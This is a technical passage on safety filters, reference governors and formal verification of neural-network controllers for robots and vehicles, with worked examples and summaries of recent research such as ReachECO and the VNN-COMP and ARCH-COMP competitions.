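Even when a designer can't prove anything about a trained network, a safety filter can check each action before it reaches the motors. The filter passes the proposed action on if the system can stay in the safe set afterwards, and otherwise substitutes an allowed action, usually the closest one. BarrierNet builds such a filter into the network as its last layer. A separate filter works with any controller, and a designer can change its constraint without retraining the controller. A reference governor instead adjusts the setpoint before the controller receives it.

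### The closest allowed action

A filter based on a barrier function h solves a small quadratic program at each step:

minimize ½‖u − u_d‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here u_d is the proposed action and u is the action that the filter sends to the motors. For most vehicles and robots, dh/dt has the form b + a·u, where the number b and the list a depend only on the state. The boundary between allowed and forbidden actions is then straight and perpendicular to a. If u_d is on the forbidden side, the closest allowed action is the point on the boundary directly opposite it:

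u = u_d + μa, with μ = max{0, −(b + a·u_d + γh)/‖a‖²}

*Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions to derive this form, the proposed action plus a multiple of *a*. Evaluating it takes only a few multiplications.

Suppose a point robot, whose action is its velocity, is at (4.5, 0) and heading for the origin. A forbidden disc of radius 1, centred at (3, 0), blocks its path. The barrier function is h = (x − 3)² + y² − 1. At the robot's position, h = 1.25, a = (3, 0) and b = 0. With a gain of 1, the condition is 3u₁ + 1.25 ≥ 0, so the robot may approach the disc at a speed of no more than 0.417. The controller proposes (−4.5, 1). The formula gives μ = 12.25/9 = 1.361, so the filter adds 1.361 × (3, 0), giving (−0.417, 1). This removes about nine-tenths of the motion toward the disc and leaves the sideways motion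 unchanged.

A proposal of (−4.5, 0) has no sideways motion to keep, so the robot would get stuck at an undesired equilibrium on the edge of the disc.

A filter can also add motion that the controller didn't propose. At (4, 1), where h = 1 and a = (2, 2), the filter changes a proposal of (−4, 1) to (−2.75, 2.25), so the robot moves sideways more than twice as fast as proposed. This happens because the filter always corrects along a, the direction in which h rises fastest, which is diagonal here.

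Each obstacle adds a condition, and the corrected action depends on which conditions are active. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) extends the known formulas for one or two conditions to any number, assuming that the active conditions are linearly independent. For a robot moving in a plane, at most two independent conditions can be active at once, so ten obstacles give 56 combinations to consider, with zero, one or two conditions active.

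### Filters that use the largest safe set

For a car, the barrier function has to account for the losing set, as the value function V does. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes V by solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, the solver works backwards from the constraint violations on a grid of states, before the controller runs. This gives the largest safe set, up to the accuracy of the grid. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and eight need 10¹⁶.

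The simplest way to use V is a least-restrictive filter, which passes every action until V is about to become negative, then applies the action that raises V fastest. With the car approaching an obstacle, the filter does nothing until the last moment, then brakes fully. The barrier condition on V makes the car brake earlier and less abruptly. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) build this gradual intervention into the value function itself and train a network to represent it.

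Dallas and colleagues study a racing car with eight state variables, too many to compute the safe set on a grid. The track is an oval with bends of 12 m radius, and the car must stay within 3 m of the centreline. Randomly chosen training states include few cases in which the car only just stays on the track, yet those cases determine the edge of the safe set. The researchers therefore generate such cases by finding points where the car touches the track edge while moving parallel to it, then integrating the equations of motion backwards from there. With a two-layer network and a short training run, adding these cases lowered the failure rate from 66% to 30%. With longer training the advantage shrank, and the failure rate fell as low as 8%. Nobody can compute the exact safe set for this car, so they judged how well the networks recovered it by comparing them with a larger network trained on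 more data.

They then tested the filter on a real car with a human driver. It changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians and cut the motor torque by more than 1,200 Nm before the bends, slowing the car from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s. Taking a bend with a 12 m radius at 13.5 m/s would require a sideways acceleration of 15 m/s², one and a half times gravity, so a filter that waited until the car reached the track edge would have acted too late. The car stayed on the track, and each correction took about 3 ms to compute. The filter's 8% failure rate in simulation is still far too high for it to be the only safeguard.

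### Filters that check a backup plan

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set. At every step, it searches for a plan of T actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one:

minimize ‖u₀ − u_d‖² subject to x₀ = the current state, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), every xᵢ and uᵢ allowed, and x_T in S_f

The terminal set S_f is a small safe set in which the designer knows how to keep the system, such as standing still. As in model predictive control, the filter applies only u₀ and plans again at the next step. A solution will exist there too, because the remaining actions of the old plan are still valid and a simple controller can keep the system in S_f for the one missing step. This property, called recursive feasibility, holds only if the model is accurate.

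The horizon T determines how much of the safe set the filter can use. Suppose the car brakes at up to 5 m/s², the filter plans 20 steps of 0.1 s, and the terminal set requires the car to be stopped. The car can slow by at most 10 m/s in those 2 s, so at 20 m/s the filter finds no valid plan, even on an empty road. The designer can extend the horizon to just over 4 s, which makes each optimization problem larger, or choose a larger terminal set, which takes more work beforehand.

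Shielding replaces the search with a yes-or-no test. Schoellig and colleagues describe a version called model predictive shielding, in which the shield simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup controller. If the backup controller could keep the system safe after that action, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it applies the backup controller immediately. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground, also relies on a fixed escape manoeuvre.

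The table compares the methods on the earlier example, in which the car is 42 m from the obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s, and the controller's proposed acceleration is 2 m/s².

| Filter | Prepared in advance | Computed at each step | Action applied at 42 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | a function h, often written by hand | a small quadratic program or a formula | −4.5 m/s² with γ = 1 per second, 0 with γ = 10 |
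| Reachability, least restrictive | V for every state on a grid | a look-up | −5 m/s² |
| Predictive | a small terminal set | a plan over many steps | 0 m/s² |
| Model predictive shield | a backup controller | one simulation | −5 m/s² |

The predictive filter interferes least here, because it finds the highest acceleration after which the car can still stop. The shield rejects the proposal and brakes fully, though holding the speed would be safe. If the controller keeps proposing the same acceleration, the shield brakes for 1.2 s, slowing the car to 14 m/s, before the proposal passes the test. It then lets the car accelerate for one step and starts braking again.

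A predictive filter has more freedom but takes more computing time. When the motion and constraints are linear, the filter solves a quadratic program. For a car that steers around obstacles, the problem is nonconvex, and a solver may return a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

### Policies that propose several alternatives

Staying close to one proposal can leave the system safe but stuck. Many learned policies produce several candidate manoeuvres with a weight for each, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. A filter that considers only the highest-weighted candidate can't use the others when that one is blocked. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) treats the candidates as a probability distribution over trajectories, with a peak at each candidate, and looks for the safe trajectory with the highest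 probability density.

Suppose the left route has a weight of 0.7 and the right route 0.3, with equal spread around each. A wall blocks the left route, and the nearest safe trajectory is five standard deviations from it. The density there is e^(−12.5) times the density at the center of the left route, so the right route scores about 100,000 times higher. The filter switches routes without a separate rule for when to switch.

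Jun and Joa tested this on simulated parking with four possible goals. In 50 scenarios a wall blocked the favoured routes, and in 50 others the favoured side was open. All the filters prevented every collision, so the results differ only in how often the car reached a goal:

| Filter, planning 2 s ahead | Favoured routes blocked | Favoured side open |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the highest-weight candidate | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
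| Filters each candidate separately, then picks one | 0 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Uses all candidates in one problem | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

With a 1 s horizon, the combined filter reached a goal in 98 of 100 scenarios, while the other two filters never reached one. The combined filter took about 80 ms per step on a desktop computer, just within the 100 ms available, while filtering four candidates separately took 237 to 351 ms. Jun and Joa can't guarantee recursive feasibility because the combined filter has no terminal set. The experiments produced no collisions, but they tested only static obstacles and a model that matched the simulation exactly.

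### Training a filter and a controller together

For a robot hand or a walking robot, even a fallback controller can be hard to write. Reinforcement learning can train both a fallback controller and a safety critic, a network that estimates whether an action will lead to a violation later. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a fixed number of gradient steps to search for the action closest to the proposed one among those the critic accepts. If it finds none, it uses the fallback controller.

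The task policy trains with this filter in place and learns to avoid actions that the filter would override. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through a learned filter and puts no safety term in the task reward. This separates task performance from safety, two aims that often conflict when a single network learns both. But the training does little to make the policy safe without the filter, so the policy has to be used with its filter.

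*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) adds a second network to a robot hand's finished policy without changing the policy itself. This network receives each action the policy proposes and adds a correction, and it is trained to keep that correction as small as safety permits. Training the filter takes about four hours and is much easier than reworking a policy that already does its task.

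All these filters depend on an estimate of what is safe. *FAITH* includes a lemma about an ideal filter but states that the lemma is not a guarantee for the deployed controller, because the learned filter only approximates the ideal one. If the critic wrongly accepts an action, no later step will catch the mistake.

### When no allowed action exists

The quadratic program has no solution if the motors can't produce any action that satisfies the barrier condition. For example, suppose the point robot is at (4.5, 0) in a current that carries it toward the disc at a speed of 2. The condition becomes 3u₁ − 6 + 1.25 ≥ 0, which requires u₁ to be at least 1.58. The robot can't meet this requirement if each component of its own velocity is limited to 1.5.

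The robot can still avoid the disc by moving away from it at 1.5 and sideways at 1.5. The current then carries it past, and it never comes closer than 1.42 to the centre. The barrier condition doesn't account for this escape because sideways motion doesn't change h at that instant. Raising the gain to 2 lowers the required u₁ to 1.17, and the program has a solution again. An unsolvable program is therefore weaker evidence of danger than membership of the losing set, and the designer can sometimes make the program solvable by choosing another gain or barrier function.

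*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test of whether any available action satisfies a single linear condition when each component of the action has its own limits. In effect, the test sets every component to whichever limit raises h most and checks whether the condition holds. If that action fails the condition, so does every other available action.

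When a solution does exist, the program has to include the limits. At (4, 1), without the current, the filter changed (−4, 1) to (−2.75, 2.25). If the robot's sideways speed can't exceed 1.5, cutting the second component to 1.5 gives (−2.75, 1.5), which breaks the barrier condition. The correct answer is (−2, 1.5), because the first component has to make up for the reduction in the second. One of the algorithms that Autenrieb and colleagues describe works this way, holding each component that reaches its limit and redistributing the rest of the correction among the others. It needs at most as many passes as the action has components, so an engineer knows in advance how long it can take. They also show how to account for rounding errors, so that the result is a command that certainly complies, a proof that none exists, or a finding that the case is too close to decide.

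The filter still has to output an action when no action complies. A common choice is to allow a violation ε and add a penalty for it to the objective. Schoellig and colleagues recommend a penalty with a linear and a quadratic term. For convex problems, a large enough linear term keeps ε at zero whenever compliance is possible. With only a quadratic term, the filter would allow a small violation to make a smaller correction, even when it could have avoided the violation.

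### When the model is wrong

A filter computes dh/dt from a model, and an error in the model can make the filter allow a forbidden action. Suppose the model in the point robot's filter omits a weak current of 0.5 toward the disc, and the controller keeps steering for the origin. On the line through the disc's centre, the filter allows less and less speed toward the edge as the robot approaches, but the current carries the robot over. Inside the disc h is negative, so the filter steers the robot outward. With a gain of 1, the outward speed doesn't match the current until the robot is 0.38 inside the edge, where it stays.

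With a gain of 10, the robot stops 0.05 inside the edge, because a higher gain pushes the robot back harder after a violation. Neither gain keeps the robot out, but it would stay out if the controller subtracted the worst-case effect of the current from the barrier condition, as described earlier.

### When the constraint holds and something else runs away

A filter can also enforce its constraint perfectly and still destabilize the system. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a cart carrying a pole, with a filter that pushes the cart to keep the pole within 60 degrees of upright. The pole stayed within that limit, but the cart kept drifting because the constraint didn't limit the cart's position.

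A smaller example from the same paper makes the mechanism clear. The system has three state variables and one action u:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u, dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃

The filter must keep x₁ nonnegative. Its higher-order barrier condition, with gains of 2 and 3, keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ nonnegative, so their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is also nonnegative. By the third equation, the derivative of x₃ is therefore at least x₃. Once x₃ is positive, it grows by a factor of at least 2.7 every second and at least 22,000 every ten seconds, whatever action the filter outputs.

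Without the filter, the original controller brought all three variables to rest, and x₁ never became negative. The filter intervened only because x₁ was falling faster than the barrier condition allows, but the controller needed this fall to bring x₃ under control. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use the filter on this system.

If the last term of the third equation is −x₃ instead, x₃ settles by itself and the filter does no harm. The system then meets what Choi and colleagues call a minimum-phase condition, which roughly requires that the variables that the constraint leaves out can settle while the barrier condition holds. Some systems satisfy it only with the right control law. When the cart experienced drag, a law that also steadied the cart kept everything bounded with a gain of 10, but the cart still drifted with a gain of 2. A second actuator can also help, because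 the filter can then impose a separate condition on the variables that the constraint leaves out.

The filter enforced the rule the designer wrote. If a runaway x₃ does damage, it belongs in the unsafe set. But designers usually use a filter to avoid analysing the whole closed loop again, and this result shows that they sometimes have to.

### Moving the reference instead

A reference governor leaves the controller and its actions alone and changes what the system is asked to do. It assumes that the closed loop is already stable, so that the system settles whenever the setpoint stays constant. Let r be the desired setpoint and v the one that the governor applies. At each step, the governor sets

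vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + κ(r − vₜ₋₁)

with the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the predicted response satisfies all constraints if v stays constant from then on. At κ = 1 the system receives the desired setpoint, and at κ = 0 it keeps the old one.

Suppose the desired setpoint is 1.0, the output must not exceed 1.1, and the closed loop overshoots every step change from rest by 20%. The setpoint is within the limit, but a step from 0 to 1.0 would peak at 1.2. A step from 0 to v peaks at 1.2v, so the first applied setpoint can be at most 1.1/1.2 ≈ 0.917.

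The reduction is temporary. If the system behaves like a damped spring, any increase in v before the peak would push the output above 1.1, so the governor holds v constant until then. At the peak, the output is momentarily still at 1.1. The governor can now set v to 1.0, because the output will fall back toward that value. The output dips to 0.98 and then settles at 1.0. *A Reference Governor for Overshoot Mitigation of Tracking Control Systems* (2020) develops a governor to reduce overshoot.

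Whether a setpoint is acceptable depends on the current state, so the governor uses a set of state and setpoint pairs. A pair belongs to the set if the system, starting from that state and holding that setpoint constant, never violates the constraints. For linear systems, a finite number of inequalities can describe this set if the designer keeps the value at which the system settles slightly inside the limit. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) traces the theory for systems with bounded disturbances to Kolmanovsky and Gilbert in 1995, and develops a governor that works from recent measurements.

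The governor can fall back on the old setpoint. If that setpoint was acceptable one step ago, it is still acceptable now, provided that the model is right and the constraints haven't changed. A governor that starts from an acceptable pair therefore always has a valid choice, whereas the barrier filter in the strong current had none.

### Neural-network governors

For a nonlinear system, finding κ takes repeated simulation. Ayubirad and Ossareh (2024), in *A Machine Learning-Based Reference Governor for Nonlinear Systems*, study a car fuel cell, which makes electricity from hydrogen and air. When demand for current rises suddenly, the air supply lags and the cell runs short of oxygen. The governor limits the current to keep the oxygen supply at least 1.9 times what the reaction consumes and to keep the air compressor out of surge, an unstable regime.

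Up to 15 simulations per step could take longer than the 10 ms available, so Ayubirad and Ossareh trained a network to imitate the governor. On its own the network broke the limits. They corrected its proposed setpoint vₙ with a single simulation, which predicts the constrained quantity ŷ(j) at each future step j and its sensitivity S(j) to the setpoint. With ŷ defined so that it must not be positive, the applied setpoint v has to satisfy

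ŷ(j) + S(j)(v − vₙ) + (M/2)(v − vₙ)² ≤ 0

where M bounds the error of the straight-line approximation. In the overshoot example, suppose the network proposes 0.95. The simulated peak is 1.14, which is 0.04 too high, and the peak changes by 1.2 per unit of setpoint. That system is linear, so M = 0, and lowering the setpoint by 0.04/1.2 gives 0.917 again.

*A Neural Network-based Multi-timestep Command Governor for Nonlinear Systems with Constraints* (Ayubirad and Ossareh, 2025) applies the same correction to a governor that plans a sequence of setpoints. The table gives the longest computing time per step in each study.

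| | One setpoint (2024) | Sequence of setpoints (2025) | Limits held in the drive-cycle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full governor | 22.9 ms | 146 ms | yes |
| Network alone | 3.1 ms | 3.4 ms | no |
| Network with correction | 5.8 ms | 6.3 ms | yes, within a negligible tolerance |

In the 2024 study, the correction mattered more than the quality of the network for staying within the limits. A network with two hidden units, trained on 1,000 samples, stayed within them once corrected, while one with ten units, trained on 16,200 samples, broke them without correction. With a poor network, however, the corrected governor followed the demand for current less closely.

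Ayubirad and Ossareh prove that the 2024 method enforces the constraints if M bounds the error. Such a bound is tedious to derive and can make the governor very conservative, so they tuned M by trial and error in simulation. The tuned value for the oxygen limit was negative, which loosens the constraint, and the proof doesn't cover that case. On a more detailed model with sensor noise and changed temperature and humidity, the oxygen ratio dipped to 1.8, about 5% below its limit. The full governor's result was almost the same, so the violation came from the prediction model that both methods use.

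### A governor whose model keeps changing

Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, drop the assumption of a known model. Their adaptive controller estimates a linear model from measurements while it runs, and the governor predicts with the latest estimate. The governor therefore can't rely on a setpoint it accepted earlier, since that setpoint may not be acceptable under the new model.

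In the overshoot example, suppose that just after the governor applies 0.917, with the output still near zero, the updated model predicts an overshoot of 30%. The highest acceptable setpoint is now about 1.1/1.3 = 0.846. A classical governor can only choose values between 0.917 and 1.0, all of which are too high. The new governor searches a wider range, so it can choose 0.846. If no setpoint in that range satisfies the predicted constraints, the governor picks one that keeps the total predicted violation small.

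In simulations, this governor kept the constrained variable within its limit for a linear system, a nonlinear oscillator and a fluid-like system with 100 state variables, of which it measured seven. In the last two, no setpoint was acceptable under the model for some periods. Oveissi and Goel describe the work as a numerical investigation and don't guarantee that the system will satisfy the constraint or remain stable.

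### Choosing between the action and the reference

A governor suits a system, such as the fuel cell, that has a well-tested controller and violates constraints mainly because of demanding setpoints. The controller still computes every action, so what engineers know about its stability still holds. The runaway variable in the three-variable example could not occur under a governor with a correct model, because all variables of a stable closed loop settle when the setpoint is constant.

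Changing the reference also makes sense when the actions are hard to interpret. *Shield-Loco* (2026) protects a learned walking policy that receives target foot positions and outputs joint commands. Its predictive filter simulates the robot and the policy together. If the simulation predicts a violation, the filter searches for other target positions and leaves the joint commands to the policy. A rule such as "don't step in the hole" is simple to state for foot positions but very hard to state for joint commands. The filter doesn't need access to the network's weights, but the policy must accept foot positions as input.

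A governor can't be used with a controller that has no reference input, such as a network that maps camera images straight to steering. It also can't make the controller react faster than it normally does. Suppose a cruise controller never brakes harder than 2 m/s², however low its set speed. From 20 m/s it needs 100 m to stop, so a governor has to lower the set speed at least 100 m before an obstacle. A filter that commands the brakes directly can wait until the obstacle is about 42 m away. If a pedestrian steps out 60 m ahead, only the filter can stop the car in time. A car can use both, with the governor handling obstacles detected early and the filter braking hard for those detected late.

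## Proving that the controller stays out, and repairing it when the proof fails

A safety filter or governor has to run as long as the controller does, but an engineer can leave it out after proving that the closed loop never enters the unsafe set. Test runs can't provide this proof, because they cover only a finite number of starting states. Reachability analysis follows a whole region of starting states at once. When the proof fails, the same calculation helps the engineer find where the controller has to change.

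### Following a set of states through the loop

A verifier can't always compute the reachable set exactly, so it encloses the set in simple shapes. The simplest is a box, which gives each state variable a range.

Suppose a car is 60 to 62 m from an obstacle and approaches it at 19 to 20 m/s. The verifier bounds the network's output over this box of states and computes, for example, that the acceleration always lies between −4 and −3 m/s². It then applies the equations of motion to the box. After 0.1 s, the distance is between 58.0 and 60.1 m and the speed is between 18.6 and 19.7 m/s. The verifier checks whether any state the car could reach during the step, including at its end, lies in the unsafe set. If none does, the new box becomes the starting point for the next step.

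The new box contains every state the car can reach, and some that it can't. Only a car that drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² gets as close as 58.0 m, and its speed is then 19.7 m/s. The box also contains the combination of 58.0 m and 18.6 m/s, which no car can reach from the starting box. Because the enlarged set always includes every reachable state, the car can't reach the unsafe set if the two sets don't overlap. If they do overlap, the controller may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that never occur.

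The extra states can accumulate quickly. For example, suppose a system moves by xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ and its controller, u = −0.5x, halves x at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A verifier that bounds u separately from x uses only the range of u, which is ±0.5 at the first step, so it computes a range for x of ±1.5 after one step and ±58 after ten.

Splitting the starting range tightens the bounds. With 20 pieces of width 0.1, the piece from 0.9 to 1 gives a u between −0.5 and −0.45 and a new x between 0.4 and 0.55, and all the pieces together stay within ±0.55. A verifier can also keep u as a formula in x, so that x − 0.5x simplifies to 0.5x and no extra states appear.

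With the 20 pieces, every state after one step lies inside the starting range. This proves that x never leaves that range, because the same calculation applies at every later step. Kresse and colleagues use such a fixed point to certify a controller for all time. Their proof requires that the boxes at step k + 1 lie within those at step k and that no box computed so far touches the unsafe set. If the calculation ends without a fixed point, the proof covers only the steps computed.

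### Verifying the network alone

Bounding the network's output is a research field of its own. For example, the small network y = R(x) − R(x − 1), where R is the ReLU, has an output between 0 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 2. Bounding the two units separately gives 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, so their difference appears to range from −1 to 2.

The leading verifiers bound each ReLU between two straight lines instead. Here R(x) equals x, and R(x − 1) lies between x − 1 and x/2. Substituting these lines bounds the output between x/2 and 1, and therefore between 0 and 1, which is the exact range. In larger networks the lines give a range wider than the exact one, so the verifier adjusts their slopes to narrow it. If the range is still too wide, the verifier splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input region or by treating one ReLU as on in one half and off in the other. Graphics processors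 can work on many of these subproblems in parallel.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the annual contest for tools that verify neural networks. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. The benchmarks include the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, vision transformers, and the image classifier VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights. The winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one, which reflects how much harm a false proof could do.

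Rounding also makes some answers uncertain. When a claimed counterexample breaks the rule only if a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the organisers give points to the tool that found it but don't use it to penalise tools that reported a proof.

This format can express an output predicate such as "the ankle angle stays below 24 degrees", but not "the car never hits the obstacle", which depends on how each action changes the next input.

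### How large a closed loop can tools verify?

Closed-loop tools handle much smaller networks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 control problems. The networks had at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, with up to 12 inputs and six outputs. Some of the results were:

| Problem | State variables | Period | Result |
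|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | proved by all four tools, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 12 | 5 s | proved by CORA in 33 s and by CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | proved by CORA in 412 s after ordinary training, 2.3 s after robust training |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | proved by CORA only with starting ranges cut to 40% |
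| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | proved by no tool for the full starting region |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of state variables. For the pole, the network chooses an action 50 times a second, and each of the 500 steps can add extra states to the computed reachable set. In the docking problem, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time", as in the example with x above. JuliaReach could prove the docking rule only after halving the range of starting velocities. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting region into 1,024 pieces.

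Training can make a proof much easier. In the obstacle problem, the robust controller was trained on whole sets of states, and CORA needed less than a hundredth of the time to check it that it needed for the controller trained on single points.

The competition also shows how much a proof depends on the model. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range. The fourth, immrax, found a violation because it models the network as updating its action continuously, while the others hold each action for 0.05 s. Both results can be correct for their own models, so an engineer has to know which model matches the hardware.

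*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains why tools for verifying closed-loop systems lag behind those for networks alone. Many closed-loop tools either use shapes suited to equations of motion, which limits how well they can analyse a network, or analyse the network and the equations separately, which loses the connection between them. Others turn both into a mixed-integer program, which becomes too slow to solve for large networks.

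Their algorithm, CLIPPER, links all the time steps into one large computation. It bounds the nonlinear parts of the motion with straight lines, as verifiers already do for ReLUs, and can then split the nonlinear parts or the ReLUs wherever the bounds are too loose. In discrete time, CLIPPER settled an airplane problem with 12 state variables and a six-variable problem about controlling a body's orientation. CORA was inconclusive on both, though it did settle the continuous-time versions in the competition.

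### A proof for trips of any length

Most of these results cover only a few seconds. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves rules for safe driving that hold for trips of any length. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, in which [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. A program can contain differential equations and free choices, so it can describe both a car's motion and anything the driver in front might do. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

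Their introductory example is a car that must keep its position p above zero and chooses its velocity v at least once every T seconds. The proof covers any controller whose choices satisfy a condition called a control envelope, which here is p + Tv > 0. With p = 10 m and T = 0.5 s, the car may choose any velocity above −20 m/s. If p is positive now and the choice satisfies the envelope, p is still positive at the next choice, so by induction the car stays safe forever.

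The full model has two cars in one lane. The front car may change its acceleration at any time, and the rear car's reaction time and braking power may vary within bounds. While the rear car is moving and not already braking hard, the envelope requires the same gap as the RSS formula, but uses the chosen acceleration instead of the maximum. With the earlier values, the required gap is again 29.35 m. The model also assumes that the front car can brake at least as hard as the minimum braking guaranteed for the rear car. This assumption rules out the earlier case in which two cars collided even though their gap satisfied the formula.

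This proof is about the envelope, but a network may still choose actions outside it. A method called ModelPlex therefore turns the envelope into a test for a single action in a single state. If the network's action passes in every state that the proof covers, the network is safe for all time. Proving the closed loop safe then requires checking only the network, without pushing boxes through the dynamics. However, someone must first find an envelope and prove it safe.

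Prebet and colleagues trained a network to choose between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. Their verifier, NCubeV, found 14,917 regions of states in which the network left the envelope. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes when the front car drove normally and 3,593 when it braked hard. The front car had rarely braked hard in training, so the network had little chance to learn about hard braking.

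They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, among cars that often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs from random starts behind a braking car. NCubeV nevertheless found 11,059 regions, and simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes behind a normally driven car and 8,713 behind a braking one.

A few of the simulated situations contradicted the proof. In 181 cases with normal driving and 40 with hard braking, the car crashed even when it braked fully from the start. The simulator's steps were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps, but the network's own choice still caused a crash in almost all of the same situations.

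The simulator's default "brake" command also only lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore speed up to 15 m/s when given this command. Prebet and colleagues had to replace the command before their proof could apply to the simulated car.

Neither network passed, but the envelope was still useful as a filter. The first network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs behind a braking car, but never crashed when a monitor replaced every action outside the envelope.

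### From a failed proof to a repair

ReachECO, Kresse and colleagues' repair method, can start with only the unsafe set and derive the rest of what it needs from a failed reachability proof, so it doesn't need an envelope.

The method applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of box-shaped cells and output one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which learn by gradient descent but become exact logic circuits made of small look-up tables. The verifier cuts its boxes along the cell borders, so each box has one known action and there is no need to bound a network's output. A repair can also change the action in one cell without affecting any other.

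ReachECO propagates boxes forward until one fails, meaning that the controller's action might lead into the unsafe set or a state already known to be losing. It then searches for a different action in that box, such that every box the action can lead to also has a safe action. If there is none, it is too late to intervene at that box, so ReachECO goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for an action there that keeps the system safe for one more step. It continues backwards until it finds one.

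In the braking example, the wrong action comes about 35 steps before the impact, so the search would have to go back through all of those steps. With 11 candidate actions per step, there are about 3 × 10³⁶ possible sequences.

When every candidate action in a box leads only to losing states, ReachECO adds the box to the losing set and tries to add the whole cell as well. This shortens later searches because ReachECO can reject an action as soon as it leads into the losing set, without following it to the collision.

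Each successful search produces a constraint that lists the safe continuations it found. These constraints can conflict, because two boxes in the same cell may need different actions. A solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints and stays close to the original controller. If no such assignment exists, ReachECO goes further back for some of the conflicting constraints. After a repair, it resumes the proof at the earliest step the change affects, because new actions lead to new states.

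The finished patch is a small circuit beside the original controller. It detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output there, and zero everywhere else.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of the procedure. One is *soundness*: if ReachECO returns a controller as certified, that controller does not enter the unsafe set from any of the given starting states. This holds for all time if the proof reached a fixed point, and otherwise for the number of steps computed. The guarantee requires the boxes to enclose every motion of the real system, so an error in the model can invalidate it.

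*Termination* means that ReachECO always stops, with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown". This guarantee requires the starting boxes, cells, candidate actions and time horizon to be finite, and the solver to find a joint repair whenever one exists. In the proof, each failure adds a constraint that the current controller violates, so every repair rules out at least one of the finitely many possible controllers.

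*Completeness* means that ReachECO finds a suitable controller if one exists. A suitable controller uses the same cells and actions and passes the box-based check for the whole horizon. The completeness theorem requires ReachECO to try every action, which Kresse and colleagues call largely aspirational. A corollary requires only that the search include the actions of one suitable controller. Neither result covers a controller that is safe in reality but fails the check because the boxes are too large.

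The theorems don't guarantee the smallest possible repair. Finding a minimal repair is NP-complete even in simple finite games, so the solver uses the best solution it has found after 60 seconds.

### Repairing five cruise controllers

In the main experiment, one car approached another driving at a constant speed. The state was the distance between the cars and their relative speed, and a collision occurred when the distance reached zero. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of test runs. ReachECO repaired all five and certified that they would never collide when started from about 96% of the safe approaching states within 100 m.

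The table compares ReachECO with other methods. The "states changed" column gives the share of states in which the repaired controller's action differs from the original controller's.

| Method | Safety information given | Certified | Time | States changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | losing set | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining on failures found by reachability analysis | losing set | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
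| Retraining on failures found by NCubeV | losing set | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| REASSURE patches on failures found by NCubeV | losing set | could not be checked | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only alternative | unsafe set | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Further reinforcement learning with STLGym | unsafe set | no | 47 s | 41.4% |

Retraining changed far more of the controller because new weights affect many states at once. REASSURE changed the least, but it started from a different network that crashed less often than most of the five. NCubeV also couldn't check the patched network's structure. STLGym received only the unsafe set, and each of its controllers crashed at least once in tests.

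The losing set accounts for only part of the difference between 8.2% and 12.6%, because ReachECO could choose among 11 replacement actions with it but only full braking without it. Searching all 11 actions without the losing set took too long at 100 m. In a smaller test that started within 30 m, the same search took 163 s when ReachECO didn't learn losing states, 29 s when it learned them as it went, and 3 s when it was given the exact losing set. Even when ReachECO was given only the unsafe set, most of its changes were near the edge of the losing set, where a wrong action matters most.

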